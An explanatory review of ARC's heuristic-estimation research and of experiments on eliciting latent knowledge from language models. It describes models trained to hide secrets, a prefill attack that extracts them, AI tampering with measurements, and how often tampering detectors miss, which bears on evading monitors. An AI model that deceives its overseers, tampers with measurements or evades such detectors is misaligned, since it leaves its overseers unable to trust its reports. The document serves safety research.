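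In its paper on iterated expectations, ARC returned to heuristic estimators, the programs that would turn arguments into estimates. ARC proposed that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. For example, if it outputs 10 but predicts that this is probably 2 too low, it should have output 12. ARC found obstacles to building an estimator that meets exact versions of this rule.

### Do unlikely results always have a reason?

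All this work depends on what the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle, the belief that if a calculation gives a result that looks extremely unlikely, there is a reason for it. In 2025 ARC stated the computational no-coincidence conjecture, a version of the principle that researchers could try to prove or refute.

It concerns reversible circuits, which scramble strings of bits so that no two inputs give the same output. With 30-bit strings, 2²⁰ inputs (about a million) end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambles these as though at random, each has a one in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would therefore expect about 1,024 such outputs, and the chance of finding none is around e⁻¹⁰²⁴.

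The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program that accepts at least one fairly short explanation for each circuit with no such cases, and rejects every possible explanation for at least 99% of random circuits. An accepted explanation would only have to show that the circuit has some special structure, not prove that there are no such cases. The conjecture leaves open how anyone would find the explanation.

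### The matching sampling principle

Later in 2025 ARC adopted a goal that it could test on particular problems. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) explains the goal using a simple plan for making an AI model safe. Developers build a catastrophe detector, perhaps a team of other AIs, that labels each of the model's outputs as catastrophic or harmless. They then train the model to make catastrophes less likely, while another program looks for kinds of input that make them more likely. Both steps require an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, and getting one by running the model on random inputs is far too slow if catastrophes are rare.

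Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only if three conditions hold, and an analysis of the model shows that they are independent. If each holds once in a million cases, the chance of all three is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Measuring this directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million. Neyman and colleagues do not expect real networks to have such convenient structure. They expect explanations to be as long as the network itself and impossible for a person to follow, so they want a program to use them.

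The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that such a program exists for every type of network. It receives the network's weights and an explanation no longer than a fixed multiple of those weights. If it gets as much time as it takes to run *N* random inputs, its average squared error should be no larger than the error from averaging *N* random outputs, which is

variance of the output / *N*.

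The principle as first stated allowed the explanation to simply contain the answer. ARC closed this loophole by having the program answer a question chosen at random from a set too large for the explanation to list every answer.

The argument for the principle is that any surprise large enough for sampling to detect must have a cause. Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. A simple calculation suggests that it outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. Sampling about 10,000 inputs can reveal the difference. One possible cause is that different parts of the circuit reuse the same bits, which an explanation could describe. Another is that only the first ten bits matter and, by chance, 49% of their 1,024 combinations give 1. The explanation would then list the bits that matter, and the program would check the combinations.

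This second case also shows why ARC requires only that the program match sampling. If there is time to check just 512 of the 1,024 combinations, both methods have errors of about the same size. ARC expects a larger advantage on trained networks, because they have more structure that the program can use.

Neyman and colleagues say that ARC previously had no standard for deciding when an estimate was good enough. It could now compare a method with sampling, by proof or by experiment. The visitor who wrote *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* had found ELK persuasive as philosophy but could not see how to turn it into experiments on current models. The new goal makes such experiments much easier, although it is further from the original question of what a model knows.

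### What makes an estimate mechanistic

The principle also requires the program to be mechanistic, a term ARC has no formal definition for. In his June 2026 overview for ARC, Winer gives the working rule that one should never assume unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. The rule applies to every part of a network as well as to the whole.

He illustrates the rule by asking for the average of a set of values based on prime factors. Each whole number from 1 to 2³⁰, a little over a billion, has a value of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeated factors, and −1 if it has an odd number.

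Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and find 520 with an even number of factors and 480 with an odd number, so their values add up to 40. These counts are invented, but they are typical of random variation. A sampling estimate divides by the number of cases checked:

40 / 1,000 = 0.04.

Winer's mechanistic estimate starts from the assumption that +1 and −1 are equally common and that one number's value tells us nothing about another's. Each unchecked number therefore still counts as 0, and the estimate divides by the full range:

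40 / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.00000004.

Both methods can choose the 1,000 numbers at random. They differ only in what they assume about the other billion.

The mechanistic estimate would be badly wrong if its assumptions were wrong. Mathematicians proved long ago that the two values are equally common in the long run. In June 2026, Winer wrote that the lack of correlation between them was unproven but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved that hypothesis in November 2026 with Claude, the company's AI. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof, which is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

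The Riemann hypothesis covers only part of what Winer assumes. It implies that the +1s and −1s up to *N* are out of balance by at most roughly √*N*, apart from a factor that grows more slowly than any power of *N*. Independent coin tosses would stay within similar limits. For 2³⁰ the square root is about 33,000, which suggests an average on the order of 0.00003, much closer to the mechanistic estimate than to 0.04. But a balanced total does not show that the values are independent. The values of neighbouring numbers could still be correlated, which is the subject of a separate conjecture by Sarvadaman Chowla.

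Winer claims that if independence fails, some argument explains the failure and would correct the estimate, though he does not claim that mathematicians will prove independence.

### Passing statistics through a random network

ARC's best results concern multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, which are among the simplest neural networks. Each neuron in a layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its weights and adds up the results. A common rule called ReLU then replaces negative totals with zero. The task is to estimate the average output, over random inputs, of a particular network whose weights were also chosen at random.

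ARC used cumulant propagation, the method from its 2022 paper, to work through the network layer by layer without running any inputs. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher-order ones measure how far the values depart from a bell curve.

A small invented example shows what each order contributes. Two neurons receive the same two random inputs, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. One neuron adds 0.6 times the first input to 0.8 times the second, and the other uses the same weights the other way round. Both totals have a variance of 1, and their covariance is

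0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96.

After ReLU, each neuron's output has an average of about 0.40 and a variance of 0.34, and the covariance of the two outputs is 0.32. A neuron in the next layer subtracts one output from the other and applies ReLU again.

| Statistics used for the last neuron | Estimate of its average output |
|---|---|
| Averages and variances | 0.33 |
| Averages, variances and covariance | 0.077 |
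| Exact answer | 0.056 |

The method needs the covariance to account for the two outputs nearly cancelling. Even then, the estimate is still too high, because the method wrongly assumes that the difference between the outputs follows a bell curve. Third-order and higher cumulants could correct this, but there are many more of them to calculate.

In a wide network, each neuron adds up so many outputs that its total roughly follows a bell curve, so the first few cumulants are often enough to describe it. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, show that tracking cumulants up to order *K* gives an average squared error proportional to 1/*n*ᴷ, where *n* is the number of neurons in a layer. With *K* = 3, doubling the width cuts the squared error to about an eighth.

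This required two changes to the basic method. Although different neurons are only weakly correlated in a wide network, each neuron is fully correlated with itself. Approximations that work for pairs of different neurons therefore leave errors in the variances that do not shrink as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues use a more exact calculation for terms that involve the same neuron and, for odd *K*, also keep one summary number from the next order. When they removed both changes, the estimates no longer improved with width.

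For a fixed number of layers, they prove that their best method needs time proportional to *n*/ε² to reach a typical error of ε, where *n* is the network's width. Sampling needs time proportional to *n*²/ε², so the method's advantage grows in proportion to the width. The proof assumes that ε is small enough and that the network uses polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU, though they expect it to extend to other activation functions.

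Their experiments used ReLU networks with up to 256 neurons per layer. They took about 17 billion random samples from each network to find the correct answer. With the same amount of arithmetic, sampling had about 1,000 times the squared error of their best methods for networks with two hidden layers, and 10–100 times for four. With eight hidden layers, the version that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling.

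The results on rare events were more encouraging for safety. Wu and colleagues changed the networks so that the average output was the probability of an unusually large value. They gave their method about as much arithmetic as 5,695 random samples require. With that many samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for events rarer than one in 5,695. Their method's typical error was below 30% for events about 100 times rarer than that (roughly one in 570,000). It beat every other method they tried until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

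These comparisons count arithmetic operations, not running time. In ARC's current code, steps that do a small share of the arithmetic take most of the running time. The authors expect better programming to fix this.

### Networks that have learned something

ARC has achieved much less with trained networks, which are the ones people worry about. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network with eight neurons per layer to copy a random one with 16. This worked, but it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training with samples. They suggest this may be because their accuracy guarantees hold only for random weights, and each training step makes the weights less random.

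ARC has also studied a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the second layer of weights. Cumulant propagation can fail here because training might produce weights that make high-order cumulants large. *Competing with sampling* describes a different method, which rewrites the network as a polynomial in its inputs. The explanation supplies the polynomial's coefficients, and the program adds up an infinite series to get the average output.

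If the hidden layer is wide enough, the explanation has room for all the coefficients needed, and ARC believes they could be learned during training. Adding up the series is harder. By November 2025 ARC could do it by brute force when the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, but it had no efficient method for layers that were merely large. ARC described the problem as partly solved and gave no figures comparing the method with sampling.

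ARC is betting that a good method for random networks can be adapted as training adds structure. Some people who followed the work doubted this. One argued that the errors in a trained network would come from structure the analysis had missed, rather than look like random noise. ARC replied that trained networks still contain all the mess of random ones, with richer structure added. In its view, interpretability researchers often explain part of a behaviour and are left with a messy remainder, without knowing whether it contains the important part. If researchers could fully account for a random network, they could then check whether their methods still worked as training changed it.

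Working in this order is sensible, but it does not show that the second step is possible. In the June overview, Winer calls ARC's ideas about structure half-baked because ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example. He writes that continued failure to find good toy examples "will be a huge red flag".

ARC's current idea is to describe structure through compression. AlphaZero, an AI that learned board games by playing against itself, has many weights, but a short program containing the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed could reproduce them. That program would take far too long to run, so ARC imagines a series of longer programs that run faster. An estimator might be able to use these programs together to identify what is special about the weights.

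A more serious objection is that an AI's weights could be scrambled. If they hid how the AI works as thoroughly as cryptographers think a program's code can, no efficient analysis of the finished network would reveal more than its inputs and outputs do. ARC's answer is to watch the training and record each piece of structure as it appears. In one version of the matching sampling principle, an explaining program receives the same random choices as the training program and has about as much time to run. If it took exactly as long as training, the total computation would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

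Watching training also helps with networks that are unusual by chance. Suppose a training program tries a million random networks and keeps the one with the highest average output. That network may have no structure that explains its high average, but the explaining program would have observed how the training program selected it. The estimator would have to rely on the explaining program's report of this without verifying it. Neyman and colleagues accept that because they want accuracy over the networks that training actually produces, rather than a proof that would convince someone who saw only the final weights. The method therefore requires access to the whole of training and would be of little use to someone who receives only a finished model.

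ARC's estimates so far also use inputs drawn from a known mathematical distribution. No formula describes what people will ask a chatbot, so ARC would have to learn that distribution from examples. Winer thinks learning it this way is safe, because nobody has optimized the outside world to fool us, while training may have optimized the model to do so.

Learning the distribution first can even reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose inputs follow a bell curve with a variance of 1 and an unknown average, which is actually 0, and we want the average of *x*³. With *T* samples, cubing each one and averaging the results gives a squared error of about 15/*T*. Estimating the curve's average and calculating the answer from it gives about 9/*T*. Winer says ARC has spent very little time on realistic versions of this problem.

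### A second contest

In May 2026 ARC invited outsiders to improve its methods for random networks. It ran the White-Box Estimation Challenge with AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine learning competitions. ARC had offered prizes since the ELK contest, including one for matrix completion in 2023, but *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* calls its earlier prize problems "either more pedagogical or less central to our agenda".

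Each entry is a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average output of every neuron in the last layer. AIcrowd compares the estimates with averages from a very large number of samples, then multiplies the squared error by the share of the computing budget the program used. This share has a minimum value, so inaccurate programs gain little by using very little compute. The lowest score wins, and the final rankings use networks that entrants have not seen.

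A program scores these entries, whereas ARC's researchers judged the ELK entries themselves. ARC encouraged entrants to use language models, partly to find out how much AI could contribute to its research now that some of the problems had a clear score. It also warned them that the software for counting arithmetic operations was easy to hack.

| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 8 | 32 | 16 |
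| Neurons per layer | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Operations allowed per network | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | 2.2 × 10¹² |
| Prizes | None | $50,000 | $100,000 |

AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) lists prizes of $25,000, $10,000 and $5,000 for the best scores and $10,000 for the best algorithmic idea. Phase 2 doubles each prize. The compute budget in either phase is enough to run about 65,000 random inputs, counting two operations per weight.

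The Alignment Research Center says in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) that it will choose the best idea at its own discretion and is most interested in mechanistic methods. It is less interested in entries that rely on heavy sampling, finely tuned constants or indecipherable code.

ARC allowed any method but strongly expected the best ones to be mechanistic. In the warm-up, the leading programs appeared to build on ARC's third-order method, combined with small trained networks that corrected the estimates. In Phase 1, contrary to ARC's expectation, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026).

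In *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (2026), an entrant who posts as jamesrahenry surveyed the published methods with help from a language model and collected measurements that show what went wrong. One entrant reported that ARC's third-order method was 46 times better than sampling at four layers but only 1.3 times better at 32, where it was also unstable. The fourth-order version ran out of memory. Errors in the estimated averages passed from layer to layer without shrinking, so they built up over all 32.

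Several entrants did better by choosing their inputs more carefully. Two teams independently replaced random inputs with the same fixed set of 66,048 directions, spread evenly by a mathematical construction. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), by one of these teams, reports a score 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling. Mechanistic estimates were still useful when combined with sampling. One entrant estimated the averages in a middle layer mechanistically and used them to correct a sampling estimate, which reduced its error by a factor of about 2.4.

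These reports may not describe the best programs. *A technique census of Phase 1* notes that the leaders published nothing, although their errors were around 100 times smaller than those of the best published entries. The leaders may have found a much better method, or their programs may have matched the random errors in AIcrowd's reference answers. Tests on new networks should show which explanation is right. AIcrowd was still running those tests for Phase 1 when it announced the rules for Phase 2.

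For Phase 2, the organizers made the networks wider and shallower to give methods like ARC's a better chance. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error of these methods scales as the number of layers divided by the width, raised to the power *K*, where *K* is the method's order. That ratio fell from 1/8 in Phase 1 to 1/64 in Phase 2, so the conjectured error of the third-order method is 8³ = 512 times smaller. If a mechanistic method won Phase 2, that would show that outsiders could improve such methods, but not that anyone had solved the problem with depth that caused them to fail in Phase 1. Entries closed on 17 October 2026, and the winners were due to be announced on 15 November, according to an entrant on the contest forum.

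### Christiano's return

In August 2026 Christiano returned to ARC as executive director, after heading AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Hilton stayed as vice president of research. Christiano said he would spend most of the next six months on ARC's own research, and he expected the organization to grow quickly.

He presents the work as a backup plan. He gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. If that happens, he thinks people might gain months or years to find another approach, but would spend much of that time on emergencies. He therefore wants ARC to do some of the thinking in advance.

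The plan depends on two assumptions. One is that everything a computation does has a good explanation. Christiano thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained almost every surprising result of this kind. Machine learning is the exception so far. For example, researchers can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain type of maths problem, but they can't predict that rate by analysing its weights. He believes this is only because the model is much more complicated than anything mathematicians have tackled.

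The other bet is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour. People discovered and explained most mathematical patterns by hand. Gradient descent now finds far more complicated behaviour, and Christiano hopes that it can find the explanations too. He puts the probability of this at less than 50%. ARC's results on random networks do little to test this bet, because those networks have learned nothing that needs explaining.

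Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. To reach them, ARC would need to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, even for models that learned from real-world data, and use those explanations to answer questions that can't be answered by sampling. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent of its present level, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

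He also thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, which would be between February and August 2027. ARC may not have much longer than that in any case. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026, Christiano gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if AI companies do not slow down.

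## How well can latent knowledge be elicited from real language models?

ARC rejects a training method if anyone can describe a possible world in which it fails, while experimenters measure how often a method works on existing models. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) draw this distinction in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They call ELK a worst-case theoretical problem and their own version an empirical one, on which they can make progress with current models.

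A successful experiment can't show that a method works in every case, which is what ARC wants to know, because a method that gives the right answer 95% of the time on one model might fail on a larger model with less familiar concepts. Failure is more informative, but ARC already had counterexamples to most methods. Experiments are most useful for measuring how often real models behave like the ones in those counterexamples, a question ARC's game leaves out.

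Experimenters also have to know the truth to mark the answers, so they choose questions that people can answer and withhold some of the answers from the method they are testing. These tests therefore rarely cover cases where the model has knowledge that its testers lack.

### Looking for consistent answers

Burns and colleagues developed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that doesn't need to be given correct answers. It takes a yes-no question such as "Are cats mammals?", adds "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another, and records the model's activations for each. It then adjusts the activations to remove the average difference between the "Yes" copies and the "No" copies, because the aim is to detect which copy is true rather than which word was added.

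A probe turns the activations into a probability that the copy is true. The probe is very simple: it multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Training chooses the weights that minimize

(*p*ʸᵉˢ + *p*ⁿᵒ − 1)² + (the smaller of *p*ʸᵉˢ and *p*ⁿᵒ)².

The first term penalizes probabilities that do not add up to 1, and the second penalizes hedging. A probe that gives both copies 50% gets a penalty of 0.25. With 90% for "Yes" and 30% for "No", the penalty is 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13. With 100% and 0%, it is zero.

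Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten sets of questions. Across five models, it was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for their bias towards particular answers. A probe trained on correct answers reached 83.7%, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between the models' own answers and the trained probe.

Burns and colleagues also tried to make the models answer wrongly by starting the prompt with questions that had wrong answers. This substantially lowered the accuracy of only one model, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. The model may have represented the correct answers internally while giving wrong ones, but starting the prompt with correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unusual prompt may have caused the drop, rather than the wrong answers in it. They did not test models that were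 lying, because they knew of no suitable test.

CCS is a simple form of the consistency checks that ARC considered the most hopeful way to train a reporter on behaviour alone, though ARC worried that false answers could be consistent too. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that this worry applies fully to CCS. The CCS penalty is zero if the probe gives "Yes" 100% and "No" 0%, and also if it does the reverse. Since this holds for each question separately, every possible pattern of answers gets a perfect score. For 20 questions, that is 2²⁰ patterns, or about a million, and only one is entirely correct.

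The proof does not show that training will find a wrong pattern, or that such a simple probe could produce it. To test this in practice, Farquhar and colleagues asked Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt at random. CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many of the probes had learned to detect which word had been added, and some did so perfectly.

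In a more natural version, the prompt said that Alice was an expert on reviews and gave her opinion, which was also chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion and ignored the review. Farquhar and colleagues caution that a probe could predict her opinion without representing her beliefs, by checking whether the word in her opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt.

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that methods like CCS find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations. Results from Burns and colleagues are consistent with this. A method that used the direction in which the pairs of activations varied most, without the consistency rule, was right 70.1% of the time, almost as often as CCS. Probes trained on correct labels worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, but developers have such labels only for questions that people can answer.

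### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether probes trained on easy questions still work on hard ones that the model answers wrongly. The team, from EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained Bob. Bob thinks the largest city in a region is its capital. He also accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he would say that 23 + 45 is 78. The team trained one "quirky" model for each combination of eight base models and 12 sets of questions, 96 in total.

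The researchers trained each probe on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested it on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They scored it by the chance that it rates a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. A probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers scored 0.53. A probe trained with correct labels on Alice's questions scored 0.87 on her hard ones, which served as the ceiling. The best probe trained only on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones. It therefore recovered about

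(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 76%

of the gap, or 75% before rounding. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, it recovered 89%.

CCS recovered 54% when Mallen and colleagues trained it on Alice's easy questions. It is attractive mainly because developers can also train it on questions nobody can label, but it recovered only 15% when the researchers included such questions.

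A probe trained on the correct answers to Bob's own questions recovered 98% of the gap, so almost all the knowledge was present in the model's activations. The other probes therefore fell short mostly because they did not find the right direction in those activations.

These results are encouraging, but the problem is much easier than ARC's. The models learned about capitals and sums from text that people wrote, so their concepts probably match human ones fairly well. Most of the models also went through only a light form of retraining, which may have left the original knowledge easy to read. When the researchers retrained all the weights, the best method's share of the gap fell from 76% to 69%.

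### A SmartVault in Python

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from the nonprofit Redwood Research, contains the closest experimental copy of ARC's example. The vault is a short computer program containing a list with a diamond in it. Code for a "protector" and a "robber" then changes the list, and three measurements cover how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether their description contains the word "Diamond".

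In one example, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond and rewrites the code that reports shine and contents. The robber then takes the diamond, but all three measurements still come out positive, which the researchers call a fake positive. A language model learns to predict the measurements, and the task is to use what it has learned to distinguish fake positives from cases where the diamond is still there.

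The training data has 5,000 trusted cases, built from simple actions that never produce misleading measurements, and 20,000 untrusted ones. Among the untrusted cases, 8,000 are real positives and 2,000 are fake, but the method has no labels to tell them apart. The other 10,000 have at least one negative measurement.

The best technique is to look for evidence of tampering. A clumsy attempt may falsify one measurement but not the others, so Roger and colleagues trained a probe to tell cases with conflicting measurements from trusted cases. They hoped that successful tampering would look similar inside the model. This probe had a 0.93 chance of rating a real positive above a fake one. Another probe, trained to tell trusted positives from untrusted ones, had a 0.91 chance of doing so. It worked because fake positives were easier to tell apart from the trusted ones than real positives were.

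Christiano helped design a third technique, exclusion fine-tuning, which is closer to ARC's idea about two sensors that agree for different reasons. The model learns to predict each measurement separately in every case. It also learns to predict whether all three will be positive, but for this prediction the researchers leave out the untrusted cases where all three are positive. The model should then base the combined prediction on the diamond, without learning that tampering can also make all three positive. This technique scored 0.89. A simpler procedure that omitted part of the training scored 0.90, so the technique probably did not work for the reason its designers intended.

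The results were worse on the other three sets of data.

| Data | Measurements | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a Python vault | Shine, hardness and description | 0.93 |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | What an auditor would find at the bank and in the accounts | Better than simple baselines, but far from perfect |
| Rules for rewriting a text | Whether the rewritten text has three properties | Better than simple baselines, but well short of the ceiling |
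| Computer programs | Whether the program passes its tests | No better than simple baselines |

The last set most resembles a problem that developers already have. A program that should add *x* and *y* but returns 2*x* will pass tests that check 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. A wrong program can also fail some tests without any tampering, so conflicting results are not a sign of tampering. Roger and colleagues could not tell whether their techniques failed here because of a real weakness or because the data was unsuitable. They consider the vault, where the techniques did best, their least realistic data.

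Even there, a good average score isn't enough for ARC, because a search for ways to tamper needs to find only one that the detector misses. Roger and colleagues chose a cutoff meant to let through 5% of the fake positives, and the two best probes let through 3.8% and 3.5%. If the SmartVault's search procedure tried 1,000 ways of tampering with the camera, about 38 would get past a detector with a 3.8% error rate. Roger and colleagues did not test their detectors against an AI that was trying to evade them. They also argue that detecting tampering would solve the average case of narrow ELK for almost anything people can measure reliably when nobody interferes, though that is a much weaker goal than ARC's.

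### Flagging unusual activity

ARC later proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, in which developers look for outputs that a model produces for an unusual reason. The experimental versions look for unusual activations instead, without an account of reasons in ARC's sense.

Mallen and colleagues ran a probe at every layer of each quirky model on Alice's easy questions, recorded the normal range of results, and flagged questions whose results fell far outside it. Their best detectors scored 0.95 at telling Bob's hard questions from Alice's. The detectors may be responding partly to the name Bob, since they still scored between 0.75 and 0.90 on three sets of questions where the models behaved similarly for Alice and Bob. But they scored almost perfectly on most of the other sets, so they seem to pick up the change in behaviour too.

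Johnston and colleagues then tried many more kinds of detector on quirky models, and none worked for every model and task. They think the technique may already be useful where mistakes do little harm, but that high-stakes uses would need better detectors and better ways of evaluating them. These results are discouraging for anyone who wants to deploy such a detector soon. They are weaker evidence about ARC's proposal, since nobody has an algorithm for finding the explanations that ARC's detector would use.

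### Models with a secret

More recent experiments often use models that deliberately withhold information. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. For example, one model writes replies that fit a female user but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. Another language model acts as an auditor and uses various techniques to try to guess the secret.

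Many of the techniques, including some that read the model's activations, improved on simple baselines. The best in every setting used a prefill attack, which needs no access to the activations. The auditor writes the beginning of the model's reply, such as "The user's gender is", and lets the model continue. Cywiński and colleagues could check the continuation against the secret they had put in the model. Someone in the SmartVault scenario could try the same attack, but would have no way to tell whether the continuation was the truth or what a person would expect to read.

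*MechELK* (May 2026) describes a method with three steps: find the parts of a model's activations that seem to carry a piece of knowledge, test whether they affect what the model does, and use them to bring the knowledge out without changing the model's weights. It reports finding latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. That could be useful to a developer auditing a chatbot, but the other 21.7% would be enough for ARC to reject the method.

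### Turning activity into text

Some researchers now train decoders that describe a model's activations in words. These decoders resemble ARC's reporter more closely than any other tool in current use. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites two of them, LatentQA and Activation Oracles, and proposes an alternative in which the model learns a second persona with access to the model's internal state.

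Other tools read out concepts without training a decoder to answer questions. Anthropic's Jacobian lens estimates how small changes at one layer affect the model's later computation, and uses this to list words for the concepts the layer represents. The first version averaged over many positions in a text, some of which added a lot of noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) instead group similar activations and mostly discard the groups that give poor results. They report preliminary evidence that this version more reliably shows the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

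A list of concepts does not show what the model has concluded about them. The word "robber" might appear because the model has worked out that a robber will take the diamond, or because it considered the possibility and ruled it out.

According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic increasingly needs to look inside its models because the newest ones do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so people who read only its written reasoning will miss more. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from seeking a full understanding of how neural networks work to research that can help with safety within about 18 months.

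Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Such monitors can be useful if they catch some of what other monitors miss. But no developer has the kind of reporter ARC wanted, one that people could trust when every other source of information had failed.

### Has a reporter chosen the human simulator?

To fully demonstrate ARC's main fear, an experiment would need a predictor with knowledge that people lack, a reporter trained on correct answers to easy questions, and hard questions on which that reporter gives the answer a person would give instead of the true one. None of the experiments described here has all three, but some come close.

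Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the quirky models using correct labels, with questions about subjects such as arithmetic and geography. The training data leaves the same ambiguity as in the SmartVault. On Alice's questions, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to report either. On Bob's questions, where the two differ, probes on the middle layers mostly still reported the correct answer, but some on the later layers were the wrong kind of reporter and gave the model's upcoming answer, which was Bob's mistake.

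But Bob's mistakes are the model's own output, so these probes did not have to predict what a person would believe. The researchers also avoided the problem fairly easily, by using the earliest layer that did nearly as well as the best one on Alice's questions. This is a crude version of ARC's idea of penalizing a reporter for relying on late variables. ARC's counterexample depended on the predictor computing people's beliefs first, but in the quirky models the truth usually seems to have been readable first.

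Farquhar and colleagues found that some probes gave a simulated person's answers instead of the correct ones. They asked Chinchilla to classify short texts by topic, after showing it examples labeled by Alice, who disliked capitalism and deliberately misclassified texts about companies but got the rest right. The final prompt did not include Alice's answer, so a probe could not copy it. Nearly half of the 50 CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given about companies, while doing well on other topics. The probes differed only in their random starting points. But CCS had no correct labels to learn from, and the other unsupervised methods were usually right about companies.

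A third case comes from the tampering benchmark, where probes that Roger and colleagues trained only on trusted stories tended to rate fake successes above real ones. Training on easy cases clearly failed here, but not in the way ARC described. A reporter that predicted only what the auditor would find should rate real and fake successes about equally, for a score near 0.5. These probes scored well below that, so they must have learned something else that happened to be more common in the fakes.

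The simplicity of the probes limits what all these results can show. A probe that only weighs and adds activations is too simple to contain a model of what people believe, so it can act as a human simulator only if the language model has already computed the human answer. ARC's reporter could be large enough to learn to simulate people by itself. A decoder that is itself a language model already encodes a great deal about what people believe, so it is better than a probe for testing whether a reporter learns to simulate people.

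*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to get beyond human judgment by training a language model under evaluators of different quality and telling it how good each evaluator is. In deployment, developers ask for the answer that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. Some entrants in the 2022 contest proposed much the same thing. ARC objected that the model might only learn to imitate a more careful person than any in training, and that objection applies here too. Experimenters could test for this by including tampering that they know about but that even their best evaluator would miss.
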